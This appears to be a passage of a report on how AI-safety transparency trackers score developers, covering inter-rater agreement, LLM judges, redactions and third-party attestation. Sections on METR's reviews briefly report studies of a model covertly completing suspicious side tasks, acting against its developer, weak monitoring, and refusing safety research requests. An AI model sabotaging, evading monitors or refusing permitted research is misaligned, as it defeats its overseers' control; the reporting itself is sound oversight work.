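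Counting unknown items as zero is usually right when grading disclosure, because the grader is trying to measure missing information. Leaving those items out would reward a developer for publishing only its best results. If the grader is scoring a company's actual practices, a zero could be wrong, since the company may do something it has not described. A range of scores shows that uncertainty better, even if it is too wide to rank companies.

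### One total or several scores

A single total is easy to report and remember, and it lets readers compare a dozen companies quickly. Companies may also care about it more than about a long table. But it combines the facts about a company with the grader's opinion of what matters, and readers can't separate the two without the section scores.

A profile, which lists the score for each section, leaves more of that judgment to the reader. A government office worried about misuse can look at safeguards, and an investor can look at governance. Oliver Habryka, who helped design AI Lab Watch's website, similarly argued in the discussion of Stein-Perlman's announcement that its numbers helped readers find the parts worth reading, usually where companies' scores differed most or were unusually high or low. This is a good argument for showing category scores, whether or not they are added up.

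Profiles also involve weighting. SaferAI's governance score is a weighted average of six parts, so an important gap in one part may not show in the score. Dividing the profile further would eventually bring the reader back to 65 separate scores.

Most trackers sensibly publish both section scores and an overall score. The Future of Life Institute lists its six domain grades under each company's overall grade, and SaferAI publishes every score and weight. In an earlier comparison of companies' policies with 42 recommended practices, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at the University of Cambridge published a spreadsheet in which readers could change a score and see how the company's total changed, which is more useful than publishing the scores alone. Letting readers change the weights too would answer many of the objections to a single total.

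A tracker could also test its ranking before publishing it by recalculating the totals with each section left out in turn, as Mushkani recommends. With SaferAI's scores, this gives Anthropic between 29% and 39%, OpenAI between 32% and 35%, and every other company at most 27%. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore stay ahead of the rest whichever dimension is left out, but Anthropic doesn't always stay ahead of OpenAI.

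## Whether two graders would give the same score

Meta's one-point lead over Google DeepMind in SaferAI's ranking depends on both the weights and who did the scoring. The average SaferAI criterion carries about 1.5% of the total, so a rater who raises one score from 25% to 50% adds about 0.4 points to the company's total. Three such increases for Google DeepMind would put it ahead. To judge whether a small gap means anything, a reader has to know how often two people would give the same document the same scores. Researchers call this inter-rater agreement and measure it in several ways.

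### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters gave the same score. It can mislead when nearly every item gets the same answer. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a guide to evaluating AI programming tools, gives an example that also works for a completeness checklist. Two raters check 100 yes-or-no items, and each finds the information present for 90 of them and missing for 10:

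| | Rater B: present | Rater B: missing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: present** | 85 | 5 | 90 |
| **Rater A: missing** | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| **Total** | 90 | 10 | 100 |

They agree on 85 + 5 items, or 90%. But two people who each answered "present" at random 90% of the time would also agree often. Both would answer "present" for 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the items and "missing" for 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree on 82% by chance. Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the raters achieved:

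κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 0.44

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It is low here because each rater would give the developer a list of ten missing items, and only five items would appear on both lists. If the raters had agreed on 45 present items and 45 missing ones, percent agreement would still be 90%, but kappa would be 0.80.

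If both raters mark every item as present, they agree on everything, but expected agreement is also 100%, so kappa is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. This is reasonable, since the ratings don't show whether either rater would notice a gap. Because kappa depends on how common each answer is, Jarmak warns against comparing values from checklists with different pass rates, and against treating any single value as good enough for every purpose. A tracker that publishes kappa should also publish the table of counts.

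Ordinary kappa treats every disagreement as equally serious. This suits yes-or-no items but not ordered levels, where a rater who gives 0 is further from one who gives 1 than from one who gives ½. Krippendorff's alpha can take this into account. It compares the disagreement between raters with the disagreement that chance would produce:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

The version of alpha for ordered levels measures the distance between two scores by counting the ratings at the levels between them and adding half the ratings at the two scores' own levels. It squares this distance, so large disagreements count for much more than small ones. Alpha also works with more than two raters, and when different people score different items.

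Suppose two raters score 20 criteria on STREAM's three-level scale and disagree on four. In both cases below, each rater gives eight zeros, six halves and six ones.

| The four disagreements | Percent agreement | Kappa | Alpha for ordered levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two are 0 against ½, two are ½ against 1 | 80% | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| All four are 0 against 1 | 80% | 0.70 | 0.44 |

Only alpha distinguishes disagreement over how much detail is enough from disagreement over whether the information is there at all, so it is the better choice for STREAM's levels, SaferAI's seven percentages or letter grades. Cohen's kappa is enough for Stanford's yes-or-no indicators, with two raters.

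### Two sets of published figures

Of the six trackers, only the Stanford team seems to have published an agreement statistic. For the first edition of the index, in 2023, two researchers independently scored ten companies on 100 indicators. According to Stanford CRFM, they gave the same score in 85.2% of the 1,000 cases, with a kappa of 0.67. This appears to be their level of agreement before they settled their differences.

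This is a better result than the 90% in Jarmak's example, because points and zeros were more evenly balanced. A kappa of 0.67 implies that the graders would have agreed by chance in about 55% of cases. *The 2023 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the same study, reports an average final score of 37 out of 100, which is consistent with that estimate.

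The two researchers still disagreed about 148 times, or roughly 15 times per company. If the same researcher had given the higher score every time, their total for a company would have been about 15 points above the other's. If each disagreement had gone either way at random, the totals would typically have differed by about 4 points. The published scores should be more reliable than either researcher's first attempt, since the team reviewed them for errors. But OpenAI finished only one point ahead of Stability AI, an image-model developer, which is weak evidence that OpenAI was more transparent.

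It isn't clear whether anyone measured agreement between raters for the 2025 edition. The 2023 figure may not apply to it, because the team has since rewritten many of the indicators. Wan and colleagues say they changed a few scores late in the process to apply the criteria consistently across companies. Their raters had evidently read some indicators differently from one company to the next.

The best direct measurement for a graded scale comes from outside the six trackers. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined what developers disclosed when they released 186 models. (Anka Reuel also led the work on Evaluation Cards.) They covered seven subjects, including bias, privacy, environmental costs and the working conditions of people who label data. For each subject, an annotator gave the developer's release documents a score from 0 to 3:

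- 0 means no evaluation, or only a generic reference to the subject.
- 1 means a vague mention, such as a statement that the developer checks for a problem.
- 2 means concrete results without enough detail about the method.
- 3 means enough detail for a reader to understand or repeat the evaluation.

Sixteen volunteers with backgrounds in AI research did the scoring. Two volunteers independently scored each of 20 randomly sampled models on all seven subjects, which gave 140 pairs of scores. The alpha for ordered levels was 0.75. It was 0.83 for a second sample of 250 scores, which covered evaluations, mostly by outside researchers, that appeared after the models' release.

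Across both samples, paired volunteers gave the same score in 333 of 390 cases, or 85.4%. Their scores were one level apart in 42 cases and further apart in 15. In two of those 15, one volunteer gave the lowest score and the other gave the highest.

The lower alpha is more relevant to safety reports, because it measures agreement between people searching a developer's own documents for information that may not be there. About two-thirds of the scores for release documents were zero, so raw agreement would have been fairly high even by chance, which makes 0.75 respectable. Still, these annotators were looking for social-impact evaluations and scoring them on a four-level scale. Deciding whether a framework addresses a risk "moderately" or "well" is harder, and SaferAI's scale has seven levels.

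Reuel and colleagues also show how a tracker can measure agreement without doubling its work. One volunteer scored most of the items alone, with spot checks by others, and readers can use the agreement in the double-scored sample to judge how far to trust those single scores.

### Trackers that publish no figure

In the STREAM study of three system cards, two analysts separately scored most of the tests in the o3 and Claude 4 cards before the group met. The group decided a few disagreements by majority vote when discussion did not settle them. Reed and colleagues do not report how often the two analysts had first agreed, although the separate scores would have let them calculate it. They write that reasonable observers could reach different scores with the same rubric.

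Only one analyst initially scored the Gemini 2.5 Pro card, so there was no second set of scores to compare. That card also had the weakest results of the three. One analyst is more likely than two to miss a passage, and a missed passage can only lower a completeness score. The later discussion and the company's chance to comment probably kept this effect small, but they don't rule it out.

Nobody can calculate how closely SaferAI's graders agreed, because no two of them scored the same criterion independently. One researcher scored three of the four parts of the rubric for every company, and another scored the fourth, risk governance. Two more people then reviewed all the scores for consistency between companies and for sound reasoning. They saw the original scores, and a reviewer who starts from a colleague's 50% is more likely to accept it than to reach it independently. Stelling and colleagues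 write that the team continued until disagreements were minimal. They also acknowledge that the boundary between 25% and 50% is not always sharp.

When one person scores the same criterion for all twelve companies, a strict scorer takes marks from every company, so the ranking on that criterion may not change. Comparing different parts of the rubric is riskier. A company that combined the best commitments on every criterion would score 75% on governance but only 39% to 54% on the other three parts. Stelling and colleagues suggest that AI companies can borrow governance practices from older industries. That may well be right, but governance is also the only part that the second researcher scored first. If that researcher gave high scores more freely, the results would look much the same.

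SaferAI partly makes up for this by publishing its reasons for all 780 scores, which readers can check and dispute. But the reasons don't show whether another rater would have chosen the same score, because a careful rater could often justify the next level up or down equally well. An independent group could test this by scoring a few frameworks with SaferAI's checklists, without seeing SaferAI's answers, and then comparing the results, but nobody seems to have done so.

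The Future of Life Institute collects grades from several experts for each domain, so it could measure how much they agree, but it publishes only the averages. The experts grade only the domains they know well, so an average may come from fewer than seven people, and readers can't tell how many.

Averaging makes a grade more stable. Suppose individual grades for a domain typically differ from the average by a full letter, or 1 grade point. With seven graders, the standard error of the average would be 1 ÷ √7, or about 0.4 grade points, which is the step from a C+ to a B-. With three graders, it would be about 0.6. The one-letter spread is invented, and the real spread could be much smaller. An expert who is strict with everyone lowers all the companies' grades without changing their order.

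The institute has a good reason to keep individual grades confidential, since experts may be more candid when companies can't identify them. It could still publish the number of graders and the spread of grades for each domain.

Stein-Perlman was AI Lab Watch's only rater, so the closest he could have come to testing agreement between raters was to score some companies again months later without looking at his earlier answers.

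### Why agreement after discussion is weak evidence

Raters who discuss their differences until they agree will always reach 100% agreement, whether the rubric is clear or vague, so this figure doesn't measure how clear the rubric is.

Discussion improves scores when one rater has missed something. Suppose a card gives the number of test runs in a footnote, and only one of two raters sees it. That rater can show the other the footnote, and both will then give the point. Another careful team would probably give it too.

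Now suppose both graders have read the same sentence, "our experts found the results broadly consistent", and disagree over whether it counts as a statement about agreement between markers. No passage in the report can resolve this disagreement. The more senior or more persistent grader may prevail, and another team using the same rubric could settle on the other answer, in which case both teams would report complete agreement but publish different scores.

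The most direct test would be for two separate teams to complete the whole procedure, including the discussion, and compare their final scores. The comparison would then account for the mistakes that discussion corrects. No tracker appears to have tried this. It would be easier to publish how often graders agreed before the discussion. That figure probably understates how reproducible the final scores are, but it at least shows how clear the rubric was.

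Jarmak recommends keeping each rater's original score alongside the agreed one, and the version of the rubric they used. The disagreements can then help improve the rubric. Jarmak describes a procedure in which experts score the same items separately, discuss the differences, rewrite unclear definitions and try again on new items. The items need to be new because raters will remember the outcome for a passage they have just argued about. Jarmak cites a team of six annotators who repeated this until their kappa reached 0.88, and only then tested an automated rater.

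### Language models as raters

Software can score the same text many times at little cost, but the scores may still differ. The AI Transparency Atlas uses a majority vote among three language models. Mamirov and colleagues do not name the models, report how often they agreed, or explain what happens if each picks a different label.

More importantly, they report no comparison with human raters. They write that they validated the system on many kinds of models, including vision models and both open and closed ones. This shows that the software can handle different documents, but not that a person reading the same passages would call them "detailed".

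A majority vote helps most when the voters make different mistakes. If each of three models were right 80% of the time and their errors were unrelated, the majority would be right about 90% of the time. If they all made the same errors, the majority would still be right only 80% of the time. Language models often learn from similar data, and in the Atlas they read the same passages and follow the same instructions, so their errors probably overlap. Jarmak points out that the number of independent judgments may be much smaller than the number of models on a panel.

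Some evidence on how model judges disagree comes from Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They had six language models judge a chatbot's answers to two groups of requests. One group asked for advice in regulated fields such as finance, or for automated decisions about people. The other concerned more obvious harms, such as violence and crime. The table gives some of the results for answers in English:

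| Question for the judges | Requests | Percent agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the answer safe? | Regulated advice and decisions | 74% | −0.04 |
| Does it include warnings or disclaimers? | Regulated advice and decisions | 82% | 0.13 |
| Does it explain its decision? | Regulated advice and decisions | 77% | 0.54 |
| Does it refuse? | Violence and other obvious harms | 95% | 0.90 |

The judges agreed 74% of the time on whether regulated advice was safe, which is no more often than chance would predict. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, rated most of the answers unsafe because it treated such advice as unsafe for a language model to give. A majority vote would have overruled it and hidden a disagreement about what "safe" means, which the people running the study would have had to settle themselves.

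The question about warnings is closer to grading completeness, since it asks whether something is in the text, but its alpha was still only 0.13. Vishnubhotla and colleagues examined some answers by hand and found that another judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was better at recognizing appropriate content than at noticing omissions. In one case it passed an English answer with no warnings but marked the Hindi translation unsafe for lacking them. A rater with the same trouble noticing omissions would score safety reports too high.

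The judges were also sensitive to wording. The researchers had each answer rewritten in ten ways meant to keep its content, and a judge's verdicts on whether the answer explained its decision matched only 64% to 78% of the time. Some of this variation may be reasonable, because a few rewrites were shorter or less explicit. But a developer's writing style could affect its score in the same way.

These results may not carry over to the Atlas. The judges assessed short chatbot answers, while the Atlas models read passages from technical documents. The six judges were also small or older models, well behind the best available in late 2026. Stronger models may agree more, but a tracker would still have to show that they agree with careful human readers as well as with one another.

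Jarmak describes a study that tested agreement in a practical way. Five people first labelled 115 difficult cases, reaching a multi-rater kappa of 0.83. The researchers then compared each model's labels with the human ones (kappa ranged from 0.77 to 0.87) before letting five models vote on all 1,902 cases. The Atlas could do something similar with about a hundred of its scores, provided that the sample included plenty of cases where the information was missing. Otherwise, in a random sample from well-documented models, a rater that always answered "detailed" could look accurate.

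### xAI's grades

The results for xAI, the developer of the Grok models, show how far published grades can diverge:

| Source | Result for xAI | What it measures | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamirov and colleagues | About 80% | Completeness of public model documentation, with most weight on safety | Documents available in December 2025 |
| Wan and colleagues | 14 out of 100 | Disclosure about data, computing power, the model and its use | First scored in July and August 2025 |
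| Stelling and colleagues | 16% | Commitments in the safety framework | Frameworks published before February 2026 |
| Reuel and colleagues | 0.0 out of 3 | Social-impact evaluations published with three models | Documents found from July to October 2025 |
| Future of Life Institute | F (0.65 out of 4.3) | Safety practices, governance and disclosure | Evidence up to 3 June 2026 |

A reader who saw only the Atlas would place xAI among the most transparent developers, alongside Anthropic and Microsoft, but its other four results are all poor. Rater error alone probably doesn't explain the 66-point gap between its Atlas and Stanford scores. The 2023 edition had roughly 15 disagreements per company. Even if that many had all gone against xAI, correcting them would have raised its Stanford score only to about 29.

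Timing is part of the explanation. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card and published one for Grok 4.1 on 17 November. Mamirov and colleagues reviewed that card when they designed their rubric. The Stanford team had finished its first round of scoring in August, and the search for social-impact evaluations had ended in October. Even if two raters made no mistakes and used the same rubric, they could have given xAI very different scores if one worked in August and the other in December.

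The topics covered matter at least as much. The Grok 4.1 card concentrates on refusals, resistance to attacks and dual-use risks, which involve knowledge that could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. These topics fall mostly under the two sections that make up 45% of the Atlas score. Stanford's index has few indicators on risks, so a developer could describe its safety tests in great detail and still lose nearly every point for data, energy use and effects on society.

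The Future of Life Institute's panel also judged matters that a model card cannot fix. xAI got an F for existential safety, governance and current harms. It did slightly better on the subjects closest to the Atlas's, with a D for information sharing and a D- for risk assessment. The institute says xAI's tests for dangerous capabilities have serious gaps, with no results on whether its models can do AI research. The Atlas has no item for that capability, so xAI could not lose points for leaving it out.

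These differences could account for most of the gap, but the Atlas's models' scores may also have been too high. When Mamirov and colleagues read the documents themselves, they found that OpenAI's GPT-5 card had the most extensive sections on safety evaluation and that Anthropic's Claude 4.5 card was the most granular. They said xAI's card concentrated on a few areas, yet the automated scores put xAI level with Anthropic. The label "detailed" may be too easy to earn, so that one page of results gets the same marks as twenty pages. The search may also have returned better passages for one company than for another.

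Separating these causes would require changing one thing at a time. Two people could score the passages that the Atlas's search returned for Grok 4.1, using the same rubric and without seeing the models' labels. If they also arrived at about 80%, the gap would have to come from timing and from what each tracker measures, not from the models' judgment. If they arrived at 50%, the models were too lenient. They could then apply Stanford's indicators to the November card to see how much of the gap remains when the document and the raters stay the same.

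## Scoring content that is withheld, redacted or shared privately

Even when two raters agree that a system card lacks a detail, they may not know how to score it, because the developer may have left it out on purpose. For example, a card might mention a private set of questions about biological weapons and explain that publishing even one of them would be unsafe. The rater can't check the questions, but the developer has given a possibly good reason for withholding them.

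### Why developers withhold details

The usual reasons for withholding content are misuse, contamination and trade secrets. A test question about growing a virus could teach an attacker something, and even describing a danger can draw attention to it. Published questions can contaminate the training data of later models. A detailed account of how a company trains or prompts its models could help competitors.

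METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) is a rare public assessment of redacted material in a safety report. In the report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe by acting against its developer's wishes. Anthropic removed five passages from the public version and marked each with a footnote, giving intellectual property as the reason for four and public safety for the fifth. METR read the full text and thought that publishing any of the five would have had some downside for Anthropic and taught the public little more about the risk.

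Even so, the labels were not exact. One of the four passages was commercially sensitive, as Anthropic said, but contained no intellectual property. METR would have added "operational security" to the reason given for the fifth. It also thought Anthropic could have published part of one passage with little downside.

A rater without the full text could not have discovered any of this. A developer could use the same labels to hide an embarrassing result, and sometimes both motives apply to the same passage. For example, an account of how a company's safeguards failed could help an attacker and also make the company look careless.

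Developers can also leave things out without marking a gap. Anthropic privately answered more than two dozen questions from METR. In one answer, it disclosed methodological problems in a test of how well the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. The model had probably done worse than the published score suggested. The disclosure made METR slightly less worried about that ability but slightly more worried that other experiments had undetected errors. A rater working from the public documents would have seen an ordinary test result with nothing redacted.

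### What the law requires

California's SB 53 lets developers redact the documents they have to publish when necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the character of each redaction and the justification for it in the published version, as far as the concern behind the redaction allows, and keep the unredacted information for five years. New York amended its RAISE Act in 2026 to bring it closer to SB 53, and its rule on redactions appears to be much the same.

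The duty to explain redactions gives graders limited information. A developer can keep its description of a redaction vague if a fuller one would reveal the secret. The duty also doesn't cover information that the developer never had to include. SB 53 requires large developers to summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results, but it does not require details such as how many experts took a comparison test. A developer that leaves out that number has redacted nothing, so it doesn't have to explain the omission.

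### Four ways to score a withheld item

Suppose a rubric has 20 yes-or-no criteria with equal weights. A report meets ten of them. The developer openly withholds the information for four more, and the report contains nothing on the remaining six. The score depends on how the grader treats the four withheld items:

| Rule for withheld items | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as missing | 10 ÷ 20 | 50% |
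| Remove them from the denominator | 10 ÷ (20 − 4) | 62.5% |
| Give half credit if the developer explains what it withheld and why | (10 + 2) ÷ 20 | 60% |
| Give full credit if an outside party attests to them | (10 + 4) ÷ 20 | 70% |

Counting withheld items as missing is the simplest rule, and the rater doesn't have to guess at the developer's motives. The resulting 50% is the share of items that the public can read. However, a developer with a good reason for withholding items gets the same score as a careless one, and can earn the last four points only by publishing something it believes to be dangerous or commercially valuable.

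Removing the items from the denominator has the same effect as giving each one the report's average score on everything else, here 62.5%. A developer therefore gains by withholding any item on which it would score below its average. If it also declared the six missing items confidential, its score would rise to 100% (10 ÷ 10), even though the report contained no new information.

The half-credit rule is harder to exploit, but the same trick would still raise the score from 60% to 75%. The explanation is useful to readers because it tells them that the information exists and roughly what it concerns. A grader could limit the abuse by requiring a specific explanation, such as "We removed two prompts because they contain steps for making a toxin" rather than "some details are confidential". Where SB 53 applies, though, developers would often earn the half point for an explanation the law already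 requires.

Half credit sometimes gives a higher score than removing the withheld items. If the report met only four criteria, with four withheld and 12 missing, removing the withheld items would give 4 ÷ 16, or 25%, while half credit would give 6 ÷ 20, or 30%. Graders need to choose a rule before they see the reports, or they could pick the one that favours a particular company.

An attestation is a public statement by an outside party that it has seen the withheld information and what it found. When full credit depends on one, a developer gains nothing by calling an item confidential until the outside party has seen it. But the 70% score then combines ten items that anyone can check with four that only the outside party has seen. A grader should publish both counts with the total.

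### STREAM's attestation rule

STREAM (McCaslin et al.) uses the attestation rule. It recommends that a developer leave sensitive details out of its system card, give them to an independent third party such as a government AI safety institute, and include that party's statement in the card. STREAM lists several criteria where publication is especially likely to be harmful, but developers may also use an attestation for other criteria if they reasonably believe that publishing the information would not be in the public interest.

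In their study of three system cards, Reed and colleagues applied this rule to the separate pieces of information within each criterion. They counted a missing piece as present if the developer had said it was protecting sensitive information and a third party had also provided an attestation.

Scoring each piece separately keeps an attestation from covering more than the outside party saw. For example, a developer with a good reason to withhold its prompts can have an institute attest to them, but it still has to publish how long the model could work, because that information wouldn't help anyone make a weapon.

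The study provides little evidence about how well the rule works, because the cards predate STREAM. All three scored zero for example questions and elicitation, so any attestations they included must have left some minimum requirements unmet.

An outside party's statement that it "reviewed the company's biological testing" could describe an hour's conversation or a month with the data. Before giving full credit, a grader should know at least which withheld details the outside party saw and whether those details matched the developer's description.

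SaferAI applies a looser version of this idea when it gives credit for outside auditing on some of its criteria. A company can earn that credit just by committing to an audit. This makes sense for a framework, which consists of promises, but in a system card the same credit would reward a company for an audit that might never take place.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

For METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report, Jurkovic and colleagues read the internal version of the section on misalignment, which included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. They relied only on that document and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. Its comments led to minor changes in wording and method and did not change any of METR's conclusions.

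METR's best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, as Anthropic had said. But Jurkovic and colleagues based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its training of the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The withheld examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of the models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

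Anthropic would probably score well on monitoring under a completeness checklist. Its public report includes an appendix on monitoring, with parts on how the company evaluated it and on its important limitations. A rater checking whether a developer describes its monitoring, tests it and admits its limits could find something for all three items. The score would be correct, but readers would not learn from it that reviewers with more examples had formed a lower opinion.

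The attestation rule could make this harder to see. Suppose one criterion requires examples of how well the monitoring has worked in practice. Anthropic withheld some examples, but METR saw them, and METR's public review could count as an attestation. The item would then rise from zero to full credit, even though the examples lowered METR's opinion of the monitoring. The credit is defensible as a measure of completeness, but a grader should print METR's finding next to the score.

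### Why readers can't correct for what they don't see

METR's other reviews of Anthropic don't support the assumption that withheld evidence always makes a developer look worse. Readers therefore can't rely on marking every company down to correct grades based on public text.

In the March review, the five redacted passages had little influence on METR's conclusions, and Anthropic's private answers mostly made those conclusions more favorable. METR had objected that Anthropic gave too little information about whether its training tasks rewarded models for seeking power, but downgraded this from a significant problem to a minor one after Anthropic supplied more results. It dropped another objection once Anthropic explained why the new model refused safety research requests less often than earlier models did.

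In November the private evidence weakened Anthropic's case. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covers another part of the August report, on whether AI is speeding up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

The public and private versions of that section differed in how certain Anthropic sounded. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but less than twofold. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two. It thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that an overall factor above two was plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator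 implied a factor of 1.97.

Both versions can be accurate, and a rater would probably have given the public one a point for stating a conclusion. But the public version left out how close the estimate was to the threshold. A rubric item on whether the developer gives a range for its main estimates could catch this omission, though no rater could have worked out the range from the public sentence.

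METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, though METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

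METR carried out all of these reviews, and all concern one company, so they can't show how often withheld evidence matters elsewhere. They do show that it can shift a careful reader's opinion in either direction. Trackers therefore can't use a score of 60% on public text to estimate what the score would be with full access, and they should describe it as a measure of what the public can read.

An outside reviewer can partly make up for redactions by reporting whether they matter. In March, METR considered what kind of material Anthropic had redacted, whether the stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions balanced the company's interests fairly against the public's, and whether they affected any of METR's substantive disagreements with the report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), an assessment with participation from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI,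 states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

A grader could use a statement like this without seeing the withheld material. If the reviewer says the missing passages would not change its conclusions, giving them full credit is unlikely to mislead readers. If the reviewer says they would, as with much of the evidence in November, the grader could still credit the attestation but should warn readers that the public text is a poor guide.

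### Can the attesting party be trusted?

A reader who relies on an attestation trusts the reviewer who made it instead of the developer. But the developer may have chosen that reviewer and may be paying them, and a company that can choose its reviewer has a reason to choose a lenient one.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators access like that of employees, and compared these evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. The writer SE Gyges responded by objecting more broadly to METR's role, arguing in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research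 centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to recuse itself if it were held to the independence rules for accountants.

METR states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments or model evaluations, which answers the part of the objection about payment. However, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and tokens, the units in which developers measure and charge for use. A reviewer that takes no fee can still depend on a company's goodwill for this access.

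METR's published criticism is better evidence of independence. Besides the October and November findings, METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February edition, concluded that the section did not adequately support its claim that the risk was very low. A reviewer that only wanted to please Anthropic would be unlikely to publish that. METR agreed with Anthropic that risk was low in March, October and November, but this may be because Anthropic was right.

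The terms have also improved. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk assessment team has. Anthropic cannot veto their publication of risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). But it kept the right to redact non-public information from the assessment that METR published three weeks later. METR could disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them, so Anthropic at least could not hide the redactions.

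Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that evaluators should publish as much as possible of the evidence and methods behind their conclusions. Other scientists could then tell which evaluators are competent without relying on reputation, and companies would find it harder to get away with hiring overly friendly ones. She accepts that outsiders would still have to trust evaluators not to lie, and that trade secrets will force some redactions.

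This remedy works least well for redacted material, where an attestation is most needed. Outsiders can check METR's reasoning about public evidence, but not about the material Anthropic redacted in November. They could, however, compare the findings of two reviewers who had both seen that material. One reviewer could be a government institute, as McCaslin and colleagues suggest, since a developer does not pay its staff. Reed and colleagues note that several developers already share many details of their tests with such institutes, so a second attestation might not require much new disclosure.

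Graders could also give more credit for stronger attestations. For full credit, they might require the outside party to take no payment from the developer, name the evidence it saw and be free to publish a negative finding. A statement that met only some of these conditions would earn half credit. If two of the four withheld items in the earlier example had a strong attestation and the other two had only a statement from a paid contractor, the report would score (10 + 2 + 1) ÷ 20, or 65%.

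## What developers contribute to their own grading

Developers share evidence with outside reviewers such as METR, and many also help the trackers that grade them by answering surveys, writing reports for the grader or commenting on draft scores. This gives graders information they would not find in public documents, but it also gives developers some influence over their own grades.

### The Future of Life Institute's survey

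On 20 April 2026, about six weeks before it stopped collecting evidence, the Future of Life Institute emailed the companies in its index a survey of 35 questions (34 according to the survey's instructions and the total of its four parts). Sixteen questions are about whistleblowing, six about outside testing before release, three about how companies use new models internally, and nine about safety frameworks, research teams and emergency plans. Most are multiple choice with room for comments, and companies can skip any question. The survey can bring out unpublished information, but the institute asks companies to leave out anything confidential and publishes the answers in full after grading.

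Five companies answered in each of the last two editions, though not the same five:

| Company | Answered, winter 2025 | Answered, summer 2026 | Overall score, winter 2025 | Overall score, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | Yes | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | No | Yes | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | Yes | Yes | 1.12 | 0.88 |
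| Alibaba Cloud | No | No | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | Yes | No | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | No | No | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Mistral | Not in the index | No | – | 0.33 |

According to the institute, 2026 was the first time xAI had failed to answer since the index began. In the institute's press release for the winter edition, *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments*, Cumming (2025) called the five responses a "win for transparency" and wrote that the companies had taken part "for the first time". That can't be true of xAI. Cumming may have meant that five companies had never answered in the same edition before.

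The table is weak evidence that answering the survey raises a company's score. Meta started answering and was the only company whose score rose, but it had also published a fuller safety framework in the meantime, which explains the improvement at least as well. xAI stopped answering and lost 0.52 points, but DeepSeek, which answered neither survey, lost 0.55. In information sharing, the domain that covers the survey, xAI and DeepSeek both fell by one letter grade, and Z.ai's grade also fell even though it answered both times.

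Answering the survey counts directly toward a company's grade, because it is one of the ten indicators in the information-sharing domain. In the winter edition, the Future of Life Institute listed completing the survey as progress for Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and advised Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud to complete it next time. The direct effect is probably small. If the experts weighted all ten indicators equally, the difference between an F and an A on this one would change a company's overall score by about 0.07 points. That could still matter to a company near a grade boundary. Meta's 1.32 was just enough for a D+, and a score 0.07 points lower would have earned a D.

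The answers themselves probably matter more, since the institute's staff copy them into the evidence for other indicators. Some contain information that a reader of the system card would not have. One question asks whether the company released the same version of its model that went through the final safety tests. Google DeepMind chose the option for companies that had changed the model further and described every change in its documentation. It then commented that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing and that the model card summary did not mention them, although its fuller reports on major releases do cover such changes. A grader who looked only at the chosen option would have credited the company with a description that the card lacked. (The institute's published table appears to show the same answer for OpenAI too, presumably because someone copied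 it into the wrong column.)

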